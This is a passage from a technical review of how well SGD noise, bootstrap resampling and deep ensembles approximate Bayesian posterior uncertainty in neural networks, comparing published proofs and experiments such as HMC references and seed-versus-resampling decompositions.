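Ordinary training does not always behave like Langevin training with very little noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result depends on the order in which the noise is taken to zero and the training time to infinity. Training without noise can stay forever at a solution determined by its starting point, but with any amount of noise, a long enough run also visits the other solutions, though this may take impractically long.

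### A bootstrap in a single pass

Averaging the iterates removes most of the jitter. For a long run, the covariance of the average is approximately $J^{-1}IJ^{-1}$ divided by the number of examples processed, and it doesn't depend on the learning rate. If the run processes each of n independent observations once, this is the sandwich covariance divided by n, which is the same as for a full refit.

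Fang, Xu and Yang (2018), in *Online Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator*, used this to bootstrap data that arrive one at a time and that nobody stores:

1. Start one ordinary run and B perturbed runs from the same point.
2. When observation i arrives, update the ordinary run with its gradient. In each perturbed run, multiply the gradient by a fresh random weight with mean 1 and variance 1.
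3. Lower the learning rate in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$, with α between 1/2 and 1.
4. In every run, keep a running average of the iterates. The spread of the B perturbed averages around the ordinary one estimates its sampling error.

When the weights are drawn from a Poisson distribution, each run processes every observation as if it had arrived zero, one or more times, which is the streaming form of Efron's bootstrap. Fang and colleagues prove that the distribution of the perturbed averages converges to the sampling distribution of the ordinary average. Their proof assumes independent observations, smoothness and moment conditions, and a convex expected loss with a single minimum and positive curvature there.

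The simulations used 10,000 or 20,000 observations, 10 or 20 inputs and 200 perturbed runs, with 1,000 repetitions of each setting. The 95% intervals contained the true coefficient in 94–96% of repetitions for linear regression, 93–96% for logistic regression and 94–97% for median regression, including data with 10% outliers.

Two hundred parallel runs take little compute for a regression but not for a network. *Resampling Stochastic Gradient Descent Cheaply for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) constructs intervals from only a few resampled runs, and *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) modifies the interval of Fang and colleagues so that valid coverage does not require a large B. The convexity assumption is harder to remove. *Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator* (2023) extends the guarantee to nonconvex losses,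 but only for runs that converge to the same optimum, and networks trained from different seeds generally converge to different ones.

### Batch noise in deep networks

Deep networks violate most of the conditions under which the fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent approximate the posterior. Once a network fits every training example exactly, neither batch noise nor random weights on the examples has any effect, so the network stops changing. The posterior can still be wide, because many other parameter settings fit equally well.

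The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the noise before that point as dependent on position, very uneven across directions and often heavy-tailed, meaning that large jumps are more common than under a Gaussian. The noise covariance tends to align with the curvature of the loss. In the calculation by Mandt and colleagues, this alignment makes the jitter equally wide in all directions, whereas the posterior should be widest in the directions of lowest curvature.

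Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, drop the assumption of continuous motion and let the curvature vary between batches as well. If it varies with variance Γ, the denominator of the one-parameter formula becomes $a(2-\eta a)-\eta\Gamma$. This makes the jitter larger, and the jitter grows without limit if the denominator is not positive. Along nearly flat directions, their approximation gives a variance that grows in proportion to η² and the number of steps, so training twice as long would double the apparent uncertainty. There is then no stationary distribution to compare with a posterior. In vision and language models, Ignashin and colleagues report a clear separation between directions in which the parameters stay confined and directions in which they keep spreading.

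Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a looser correspondence. In their experiments, the weights moved more slowly late in training than Brownian motion would predict, which they attribute to the shape of the low-loss regions. They conclude that the local steady state is a tempered posterior (or power posterior), modified by how easily training can reach each region. This result assumes large batches, the existence of a steady state and noise that a single number can describe. Even then, the correspondence is local and the posterior's power depends on the training settings, so the spread would still need calibrating. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also treats training with small steps and batches as sampling from a tempered posterior, but assumes noise in every direction, with a covariance that changes slowly with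 the weights.

### Which functions training finds

Different weights can produce the same predictions, so SGD could sample weights badly and still find functions with about their posterior probabilities. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training a network a million times, from new random weights each time, to separate odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used 10,000 training images, and each function was identified by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. The paper compared how often training found each function with how often the function appeared among a million samples from a Gaussian-process posterior. Sampling from this posterior approximates drawing random weights until a network fits the training data.

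The frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other architectures, datasets and optimisers. They concluded that networks generalise well mainly because of their prior, meaning the functions that random weights tend to produce, and that the optimiser has a secondary effect.

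A factor of ten is small compared with 10³⁰, but large if the goal is calibrated probabilities. The runs also differed in their initial weights, so the agreement cannot show that the sampling comes from batch noise. The posterior uses the initialisation distribution as its prior, which may not reflect anyone's beliefs.

Later researchers have argued mostly about why neural networks generalise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) sets out the volume hypothesis, under which, apart from the loss, the kind of network that training produces depends mainly on how much of the weight space each kind occupies. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that a version of this hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, when the width is large compared with the depth. In that case, good generalisation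 requires gradient descent.

Experiments had also disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until they fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and found support for the hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the size of the dataset explains the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, using a method from statistical physics to estimate the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits all the training data. For the smallest of their three architectures on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

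| Training images | Random weights that fit | Stochastic gradient descent | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The advantage of training over random sampling shrinks as the data grow, but at 600 images it is still 6.7 points with small batches and 13.5 with full ones. Training at these data sizes therefore does not sample from the posterior whose prior treats all weight settings as equally likely. Pakman and colleagues also object that Mingard and colleagues' argument relies on strong assumptions such as infinite width, though the binary networks Pakman and colleagues used are unusual too. Batch noise is an unlikely source of the advantage over random sampling, because full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, had the higher average accuracy in 16 of Pakman and colleagues'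 18 comparisons with the stochastic version.

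## How close ensembles come to the Bayesian posterior

Perturbing the targets and the prior gives exact posterior samples in a linear model with Gaussian noise, and a suitable correction gives them for an infinitely wide network too. No exact result covers ordinary nonlinear networks. For these, researchers have analysed where the ensemble members end up after training, and have compared the ensembles' predictions with those of a sampler that requires a very large amount of computation.

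### Does each training step help?

Milios, Michiardi and Filippone tried to extend the linear result to networks in *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020), and restated the argument more briefly in *Parametric Bootstrap Ensembles as Variational Inference* (2021). In their version of sample-then-optimise, each ensemble member starts training from its own prior draw. They asked whether each small gradient step reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the members' distribution q and the posterior.

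A step affects the divergence in two ways. It moves members to where the posterior density is higher, which reduces the divergence, but it also pulls them together, which can increase it. Let log p be the log posterior and log p̃ the perturbed version that a member climbs. If a small step applies the same map to all members, the divergence does not increase as long as

$$E_q\big[\nabla\log p^\top\,\nabla\log\tilde p\big] \;\ge\; -E_q\big[\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\log\tilde p\big]$$

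The left side is the gain in log density, and the right side measures how strongly the step pulls members together. When the posterior has a single peak, training without perturbations eventually violates the condition, because the gradients vanish as the members reach the peak while the curvature there stays nonzero.

Milios and colleagues conclude that, with perturbations, the condition always holds if the network's output has no curvature in any single weight. A ReLU network's output has no such curvature almost everywhere, because it is piecewise linear in each weight when the others stay fixed. Training would therefore never move a ReLU ensemble further from the posterior.

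However, the proof does not establish this. It treats a member's weights as independent of that member's perturbation, although the member starts at its own prior draw and trains on the same noisy targets throughout. One lemma also has a sign error. The perturbed gradient is the true gradient plus noise with mean zero, so its average squared length must be larger than the true gradient's, but the lemma makes it smaller. With the sign corrected and independence still assumed, the condition for a ReLU network f with m weights, noise variance σ² and prior variance τ² becomes

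$$E_q\|\nabla\log p\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n E_q\|\nabla f(x_i)\|^2 + \frac{m}{\tau^2}$$

In the linear example with four observations, where the posterior variance is 0.2, this requires the members' mean squared distance from the posterior mean to be at least 0.2. The real procedure still works in that example, and the members' variance falls steadily from 1 to 0.2, because each member keeps the same perturbation throughout training. The proof assumes there is no such dependence between steps. If the noise were redrawn at every tiny step, it would average out and all the members would end up at the posterior mean.

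Even a valid guarantee of this kind would not show that the divergence reaches zero, as Milios and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment on a ReLU network with two weights and 24 data points, the divergence between 200 ensemble members and Markov chain Monte Carlo samples did fall throughout training, but the two distributions did not end up identical. For an eight-layer network with about 18,000 weights, the members' curves looked similar to the sampled ones.

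Ensembles of 200 networks had a lower negative log-likelihood than a stochastic-gradient sampler with the same one-layer architecture on seven of nine standard regression datasets, though often by less than the variation between data splits. This is a good result for prediction but, as with random weights, only weak evidence that the ensembles' spread is right.

### Peaks and the volume around them

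Perturbations spread ensemble members around a solution, but which solution a member reaches also depends on where it starts. The posterior probability of a region is its average density multiplied by its volume, and optimisation moves towards higher density without accounting for volume. Suppose a posterior over one parameter has two peaks of equal height, one ten times as wide as the other. The wide peak holds 91% of the probability, but if half of the random starts lead to each peak, only 50% of the members end up there. In many dimensions, small differences in width multiply into large differences in volume. A peak that is 5% wider in each of 100 directions has about 130 times the volume.

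Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove what a deep ensemble samples instead. Let Q₀ be the distribution of the starting weights, and let Θᵢ be the set of starting points from which gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads to the local minimum mᵢ. After long training, each member's distribution is

$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}$$

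where $\delta_{m_i}$ places all its probability on the point mᵢ. Each minimum gets the share of random starts that lead to it, whatever its posterior probability. A poor minimum that is easy to reach can attract more members than a good one. The theorem assumes that the minima can be counted, whereas the minima of a network usually form continuous families. Wild and colleagues note that the dependence on the starting distribution remains in that case.

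Their derivation also shows what an ordinary ensemble lacks. They optimise a distribution Q over weights instead of a single setting:

$$\min_Q \int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q, P)$$

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, P the prior and λ = 1, the minimiser is the posterior. Gradient descent on this objective is Langevin dynamics, in which every member moves downhill with random noise added to its steps. With λ = 0, the noise disappears and the members train independently, as in a deep ensemble, and the objective has no term that favours spread among them. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

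Adding Langevin noise may change little in practice. Wild and colleagues trained 20 members on a one-dimensional loss with 2,000 minima, using ordinary training, training with noise, and training with both noise and a force that pushes members apart. From the same starting points, members reached the same minima under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. A member that starts near one minimum rarely escapes to another, so the noise cannot correct the share of members at each minimum in any practical amount of time. On eight regression datasets, ordinary ensembles had the best test likelihood on three, ensembles with noise on three, and ensembles with noise and repulsion on two.

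### Making the members repel each other

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, replace the random noise with a force between members. If ρ is the current distribution of the members and π the posterior, moving each member with velocity

$$\nabla\log\pi(w) - \nabla\log\rho(w)$$

reduces the divergence from the posterior as fast as possible, in the geometry they use. The first term pulls members towards high posterior density and the second pushes them out of crowded regions. The forces balance everywhere once ρ equals π. Because ρ is unknown, the method estimates it from the members with a kernel k, a function that is large when two members are close together:

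$$\nabla\log\rho(w_i) \approx \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}$$

D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the members converge to the posterior when their number goes to infinity and the estimate becomes exact. With few members, the error can be large. For example, with two members, a single weight whose posterior is N(0, 1), and the kernel exp(−(w − w′)²/h), the forces balance when the members are on opposite sides of the centre, each at a squared distance of (h/4) ln((4 − h)/h). The best choice of h places them only 0.53 from the centre, whereas posterior draws have a root-mean-square distance of 1. If h is 2 or more, both members collapse onto the peak. An ensemble of five or ten networks with millions of weights is much further from the limit in the proof.

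Wild and colleagues combine repulsion with Langevin noise and also prove convergence as the number of members and the training time go to infinity. The limit is the unique minimiser of an objective with an extra repulsion term, so it generally differs from the ordinary posterior.

### Different weights, same function

Repulsion between weights can also fail to make predictions more diverse, because two networks with very different weights can make identical predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies the consequences of this redundancy in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Ten hidden units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways that all give the same function, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish between them.

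A network with more units than it needs has further freedom. Suppose the true function is ReLU(x), which one unit with both weights equal to 1 can represent. A network with two such units can split the work between them:

$$0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x) + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Any split with weights √c and √(1 − c) gives the same function and the same penalty on the squared weights. The posterior over weights therefore stays spread along a continuous family of solutions, even as the variance of the predictions goes to zero with more data.

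Rügamer also finds a case where a deep ensemble matches the posterior. If the network has exactly as many units as it needs and the data are unlimited, both distributions consist of equally likely reorderings of the units in one solution. This holds only if the penalty fixes the scale of each unit. Under a Gaussian prior of fixed width, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes the prior density but not the function, so the posterior keeps some spread that the ensemble lacks.

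Rügamer counts the remaining uncertainty about weights as epistemic and wants to measure it. But this uncertainty doesn't affect predictions, and no amount of data would remove it. The posterior over functions is therefore a better comparison than the posterior over weights when the goal is to find out whether more data would change an ensemble's predictions.

D'Angelo and Fortuin take this into account in a second version of their method, which repels members whose outputs are similar on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression with two clusters of data, ordinary ensembles and weight repulsion showed too little uncertainty in the gap between the clusters, while function repulsion came close to the reference posterior there. The practical algorithm compares functions at only a few inputs and converts the repulsion into weight updates, so the convergence proof does not fully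 cover it.

The benefits on images were mixed. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, one version of function repulsion raised the probability of ranking a handwritten digit as more uncertain than a clothing image from 0.958 to 0.971. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it lowered the same measure from 0.843 to 0.791, and CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%. When the images were ranked by how much the members differed, instead of by the entropy of their average prediction, repulsion raised the measure slightly, from 0.736 to 0.758. Other researchers have applied repulsion to internal features or to gradients with respect to the input, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

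### Measuring the distance from the posterior

To measure how far an ensemble is from the posterior, researchers need a reliable sample from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can provide one if it runs long enough, because the distribution of its samples converges to the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for simulation errors. Each step uses the gradient on the full dataset.

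Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this at a scale that had seemed impractical. They used 512 specialised processors to sample from the posterior of a 20-layer network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

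The table compares the average predictions of methods that need less compute with this reference. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and the reference predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The top row compares one of the reference's three chains with the other two, to show how closely the chains agree. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, and the cyclical sampler repeatedly raises and lowers its step size to reach new regions of weight space.

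| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% |
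| Cyclical sampler with momentum | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% |

The deep ensemble is much closer to the reference than a single network or variational inference is, and about as close as Langevin dynamics. In Izmailov and colleagues' table, Langevin dynamics is closer than the ensemble in total variation on the ordinary test images, although they write the reverse in the text. None of the methods matches the reference as closely as the reference's own chains match each other.

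The reference chains did not fully agree with one another. A standard check compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed it, but some individual weights failed badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that accuracy differed between the three chains by up to 8% on some types of corrupted image, much more than it varied within a chain. The chains were therefore probably exploring different parts of the posterior, so small differences between methods in the table may mean little.

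A closer match to the posterior did not always mean better predictions. On the corrupted images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 70.9% correctly and the deep ensemble 77.0%. The comparison dates from 2021 and used a small network trained on unperturbed data without data augmentation. Few users train ensembles of 50 members, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes too much computation for today's large models.

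### Good averages and correct spread

The variety of solutions that networks reach from different random starts may explain why ensembles come so close to the posterior despite sampling the wrong distribution. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, attribute the success of ensembles to this variety. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often pairs of networks chose different classes. Networks from different random starts differed substantially. Samples taken around one trained network, with dropout, Gaussian noise or steps in random directions, stayed much closer to that network's predictions. At a given accuracy, separate starts gave more variety than any of these methods, and the advantage was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

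Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat this as a numerical integration problem. The Bayesian prediction is an average over all weights, in proportion to their posterior probability, but users typically have enough compute for only 10 to 100 networks. A second network improves the estimate of that average a lot if it is good and makes different predictions from the first, but only a little if it is near the first. The networks do not have to be posterior samples, and random samples might even include near-duplicates that waste compute. In a small regression problem, they used 5,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples as the reference. Adding members to a deep ensemble brought its predictions much closer to the reference, whereas drawing more samples from a variational approximation barely helped.

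Izmailov and colleagues, however, found that a single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain produced diverse predictions from one starting point, and that two or three chains were only slightly better for the same total computation. The posterior seems to contain connected regions with many different functions. Fort and colleagues' experiment therefore shows the limits of crude sampling around one solution, which a better sampler can overcome with much more computation.

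Wilson and Izmailov also reply to the objection that a deep ensemble does not converge to the posterior as it gains members. They point out that Gaussian variational approximations don't either, yet researchers routinely call them Bayesian. This fairly answers a dispute over labels, but it doesn't help someone who needs posterior samples. As D'Angelo and Fortuin object, averaging well over several hypotheses does not guarantee sampling from the right distribution.

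If ensemble members are like points chosen to estimate an average efficiently, as in the numerical-integration argument, they need not vary as much as posterior draws, so the ensemble's spread may be wrong. Suppose the posterior for some prediction is an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1). An ensemble with half its members at each peak has the correct mean of 0, but a variance of 4 instead of 5, because it omits the variation around each peak. In classification, an ensemble can miss the spread entirely. If its members all predict 0.5, as in the first section's table, they have the same average as posterior samples split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, but they don't disagree at all.

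Something similar happens in real posteriors. For some CIFAR-10 images, Izmailov and colleagues saw the sampler alternate between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and one near 0. Their agreement and total-variation scores compare only average predictions, so an ensemble could score perfectly on both without reproducing any of this alternation.

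## Resampled data compared with random seeds

When each ensemble member has its own resample and its own seed, the spread combines data variability with training randomness, and users can't tell from the spread alone how much each contributes. Training on a resample makes each network less accurate, so if seeds alone produce most of the spread, users may do better to train every member on the full dataset.

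### Splitting the disagreement

To separate the two sources, Jain and Bates train several seeds on each of several resampled datasets. Write p(D, s) for the probabilities predicted by a network trained on dataset D with seed s, and $\bar p(D)$ for their average over seeds. The disagreement of all the networks then splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big(E_D\,\bar p(D)\big) - E_D\,H\big(\bar p(D)\big)}_{\text{resampling term}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_D\Big[H\big(\bar p(D)\big) - E_s\,H\big(p(D,s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{seed term}}$$

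The resampling term is the disagreement between networks trained on different datasets, after averaging over seeds. The seed term is the disagreement between networks trained on the same dataset with different seeds, averaged over datasets.

Suppose there are only two possible resamples and two seeds. The networks trained on one resample predict 0.9 and 0.5, and those trained on the other predict 0.7 and 0.3. The averages for the two resamples are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6. The entropy of the overall average is 0.971 bits, the mean entropy of the two resample averages is 0.941, and the mean entropy of the four networks is 0.808. The resampling term is the first entropy minus the second, or 0.030 bits, and the seed term is the second minus the third, or 0.133 bits.

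A deep ensemble has no resampling term. Its disagreement corresponds to the seed term, but for networks trained on the full dataset.

Jain and Bates measured these quantities on four classification tasks. They trained image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on AG News, which has news articles on four topics. To classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained image model. For every task except ImageNet, they used 25 reweighted datasets with 25 seeds each, plus a deep ensemble of 25, for a total of 650 networks per task. For ImageNet they used ten of each, for a total of 110 networks. They drew the data weights from the Dirichlet distribution.

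The table shows how large the resampling term and the deep ensemble's disagreement were relative to the seed term, estimated from straight-line fits across the test examples. The last column gives the rank correlation between the deep ensemble's disagreement and the seed term.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling term / seed term | Deep ensemble / seed term | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
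| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Resampling therefore accounts for roughly 10% of the total disagreement on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the skin lesions. The true shares are probably somewhat smaller, because an average over 25 seeds still contains 1/25 of the variance between seeds, which the calculation counts as variance between datasets. This adds about 0.04 to each ratio, or 0.10 for ImageNet with its ten seeds, so the ImageNet ratio should be closer to 0.20.

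The ratio was highest in the two tasks that used pretrained models. Their networks share most of their starting weights or features, so fewer of these depend on the seed, which probably explains part of the difference. The amount of data seems to matter less. When Jain and Bates reduced CIFAR-10 to 5% of its images, the ratio rose only to 0.21.

The type of weight also mattered. With the multinomial weights of the classic bootstrap, the ratio rose to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on AG News, and fell slightly to 0.61 on the skin lesions. In large-sample theory, the two types of weight give the same spread because both have a variance of about 1. But once a network fits an example almost perfectly, the size of a nonzero weight hardly matters, whereas a weight of zero removes the example.

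These ratios come from fairly weak networks. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and classified 83% of test images correctly. The ImageNet networks used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and reached 55%. Longer training might raise or lower the ratios.

Jain and Bates also tried to estimate the effect of reweighting without retraining. They used influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss to approximate how a trained network's weights would change if some examples counted for more. Applied to a single network for handwritten digits, influence functions produced about a tenth as much disagreement as Monte Carlo dropout. One likely reason is that the approximation stays near one solution and leaves out training randomness. This is only weak support for the main result, because dropout is not a reliable guide to how much disagreement there should be.

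### The theorem and the experiments

Jain and Bates conclude that a deep ensemble captures most of the Bayesian quantity, and they take this as a theoretical justification for deep ensembles. Their theorem from the first section equates bootstrap disagreement with the Bayesian quantity in large samples. In their experiments, the seed term makes up most of the bootstrap disagreement, and a deep ensemble closely matches the seed term.

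The theorem requires conditions under which the seed term would be negligible. The model must be correct and have a single best parameter value, and training on each reweighted dataset must get very close to the point where the gradient is zero. Training from any two seeds would then give parameters that differ by much less than 1/√n, while reweighting would move the parameters by about 1/√n. As the data grow, the resampling term would make up nearly all of the disagreement, and a deep ensemble would show almost none of it.

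In the two-parameter logistic regression, the bootstrap closely reproduces the posterior, but the members of a deep ensemble would all agree because the loss has only one minimum.

The large seed terms are therefore evidence that the theorem does not apply to these networks. The split into two terms does not depend on the theorem's assumptions, so the measured ratios are still informative, but they cannot show that the total is close to the Bayesian quantity.

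The seed term can still measure missing information. In the earlier linear model with two weights and a single training example at (1, 0), members disagree at (0.6, 0.8) only because of their seeds, since resampling a dataset of one example changes nothing. A second, noiseless example at (0, 1) would remove all the disagreement, so the entire seed term is due to a lack of data, although its size depends on the arbitrary scale of the starting weights. In other cases, members may disagree because training stopped too early, and longer training might bring their predictions closer. The decomposition does not distinguish between these two causes.

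For the same reason, a suggestion by Jain and Bates needs qualifying. They suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data, since seeds contribute the larger share. This is reasonable for the average prediction, which depends less on the particular seeds as the ensemble grows. But the predictions of individual members vary just as much in a bigger ensemble. More data can reduce both the seed term and the resampling term.

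### Comparison with new datasets

Resampling one dataset only approximates drawing new ones. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, compared several methods with a reference built from separate datasets. For a synthetic regression problem they could generate as much data as they liked, so they drew 20 datasets and trained ten seeds on each. For a real problem, predicting how long New York taxi rides take, they divided 1.2 million rides into 100 separate subsets and trained five seeds on each. The variance of all these networks' predictions contains both sources of spread in full. They then trained ordinary ensembles on single datasets of the same size:

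| Average variance of the predictions | Synthetic, 100 examples | Synthetic, 500 examples | Taxi rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |

On the taxi data, training randomness accounts for 0.0096 of the reference variance and data variability for 0.0033. But each subset's average uses only five seeds, so more than half of the 0.0033 could be leftover training randomness. The deep ensemble's variance is 0.0083, fairly close to the 0.0096 from training randomness alone. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that common methods capture data variability or training randomness but not both.

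A bootstrap ensemble should be an exception, since its members differ in both their data and their seeds, but in these tests it had slightly less variance than the deep ensemble. One reason may be that each member trained on a sample only 60% as large as the dataset. If Jiménez and colleagues drew these samples without replacement, the samples would overlap too much, which for a simple mean would give only two thirds of the correct variance. But that cannot explain why the total variance was no larger than with seeds alone.

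On the synthetic data, the variance of both ensembles is so far below the reference variance that a lack of data variability is unlikely to be the only cause. Jiménez and colleagues found that training randomness made up most of the reference variance at almost every input, yet with 100 examples the deep ensemble's variance was only about a sixth of the reference total. Differences in training length may have contributed, because the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50 to 500.

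The reference variance fell by two thirds when the datasets grew from 100 to 500 examples. Data variability and training randomness both fell, so in this problem more data reduced the disagreement between seeds.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This holds for the two ensembles in the table but not for every method they tested. On the taxi data, their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler had a variance of 0.115, about nine times the reference. The reference measures only variance, so it omits any bias that all the networks share.

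### What resampling costs

Resampling needs no additional networks, because each ensemble member can have its own resample as well as its own seed. But it lowers accuracy, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) tested ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Their average predictions were less accurate with resampling than with random starting weights alone. Resampling leaves out some examples and duplicates others, and either could have lowered accuracy. A further test on CIFAR-10 used 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the original number, without duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing examples seem to be the main cause.

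Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) examined the same explanation in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* Even after they adjusted for the share of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles were no better than simpler baselines. The two results are compatible, because missing examples can explain why resampling does harm even if preventing that harm doesn't by itself produce a benefit. Nixon and colleagues therefore question whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

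Dirichlet weights keep every example, but they still lowered the average accuracy of the networks trained by Jain and Bates from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 51% on ImageNet. Unequal weights make estimates less precise. When the weights have a variance of 1, as both Dirichlet and multinomial weights roughly do, n examples determine a mean only as precisely as n/2 equally weighted ones. Averaging many linear models restores this precision because the perturbations cancel, but averaging a small ensemble of networks does not seem to restore all of it.

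Less accurate members can still improve an ensemble if their errors are different enough. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) combined an ImageNet classifier that was 76.2% accurate with a model trained on captioned images that was 63.3% accurate, and together they reached 77.7%. The models that helped most were trained on a different dataset or with a different loss, and often both. Bootstrap resamples are much more alike, since any two share about 63% of their distinct examples. In the ensembles tested so far, the extra variety from resampling has usually been too small to make up for the loss in accuracy. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that a bootstrapped ensemble can even be worse than a single network trained on all the data.

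In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions, *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports similar harm. When each member of an ensemble ignored a random quarter of the recorded experience, performance fell in the environments tested. The paper does not identify a single cause. The members had less data and effectively smaller batches, and they also differed more from one another, which can be a disadvantage when each has to learn from actions that the others chose.

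### Predictions at several inputs at once

Dwaracherla and colleagues reply that these negative results come from unfavourable tests. They point out that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and scored each prediction separately. Such scores depend only on the members' average prediction at each input, so they can leave out most of what the spread among members contributes. A joint prediction is a single probability distribution over the outcomes at several inputs, including how those outcomes depend on each other.

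Suppose two members predict yes-or-no outcomes at inputs A and B. To compute the probability of "yes" at both, multiply each member's two probabilities and then average over the members. The table shows three ensembles that give the same predictions when A and B are considered separately:

| Member 1 at A, B | Member 2 at A, B | Yes at A (and at B) | Yes at both | Yes at B after yes at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
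| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In the second ensemble, a "yes" at A makes a "yes" at B more likely, because it is evidence for Member 1, which predicts "yes" at both. In the third, a "yes" at A makes a "yes" at B unlikely. In the first, it doesn't change the probability of a "yes" at B. These differences matter to anyone who observes some outcomes before making further decisions.

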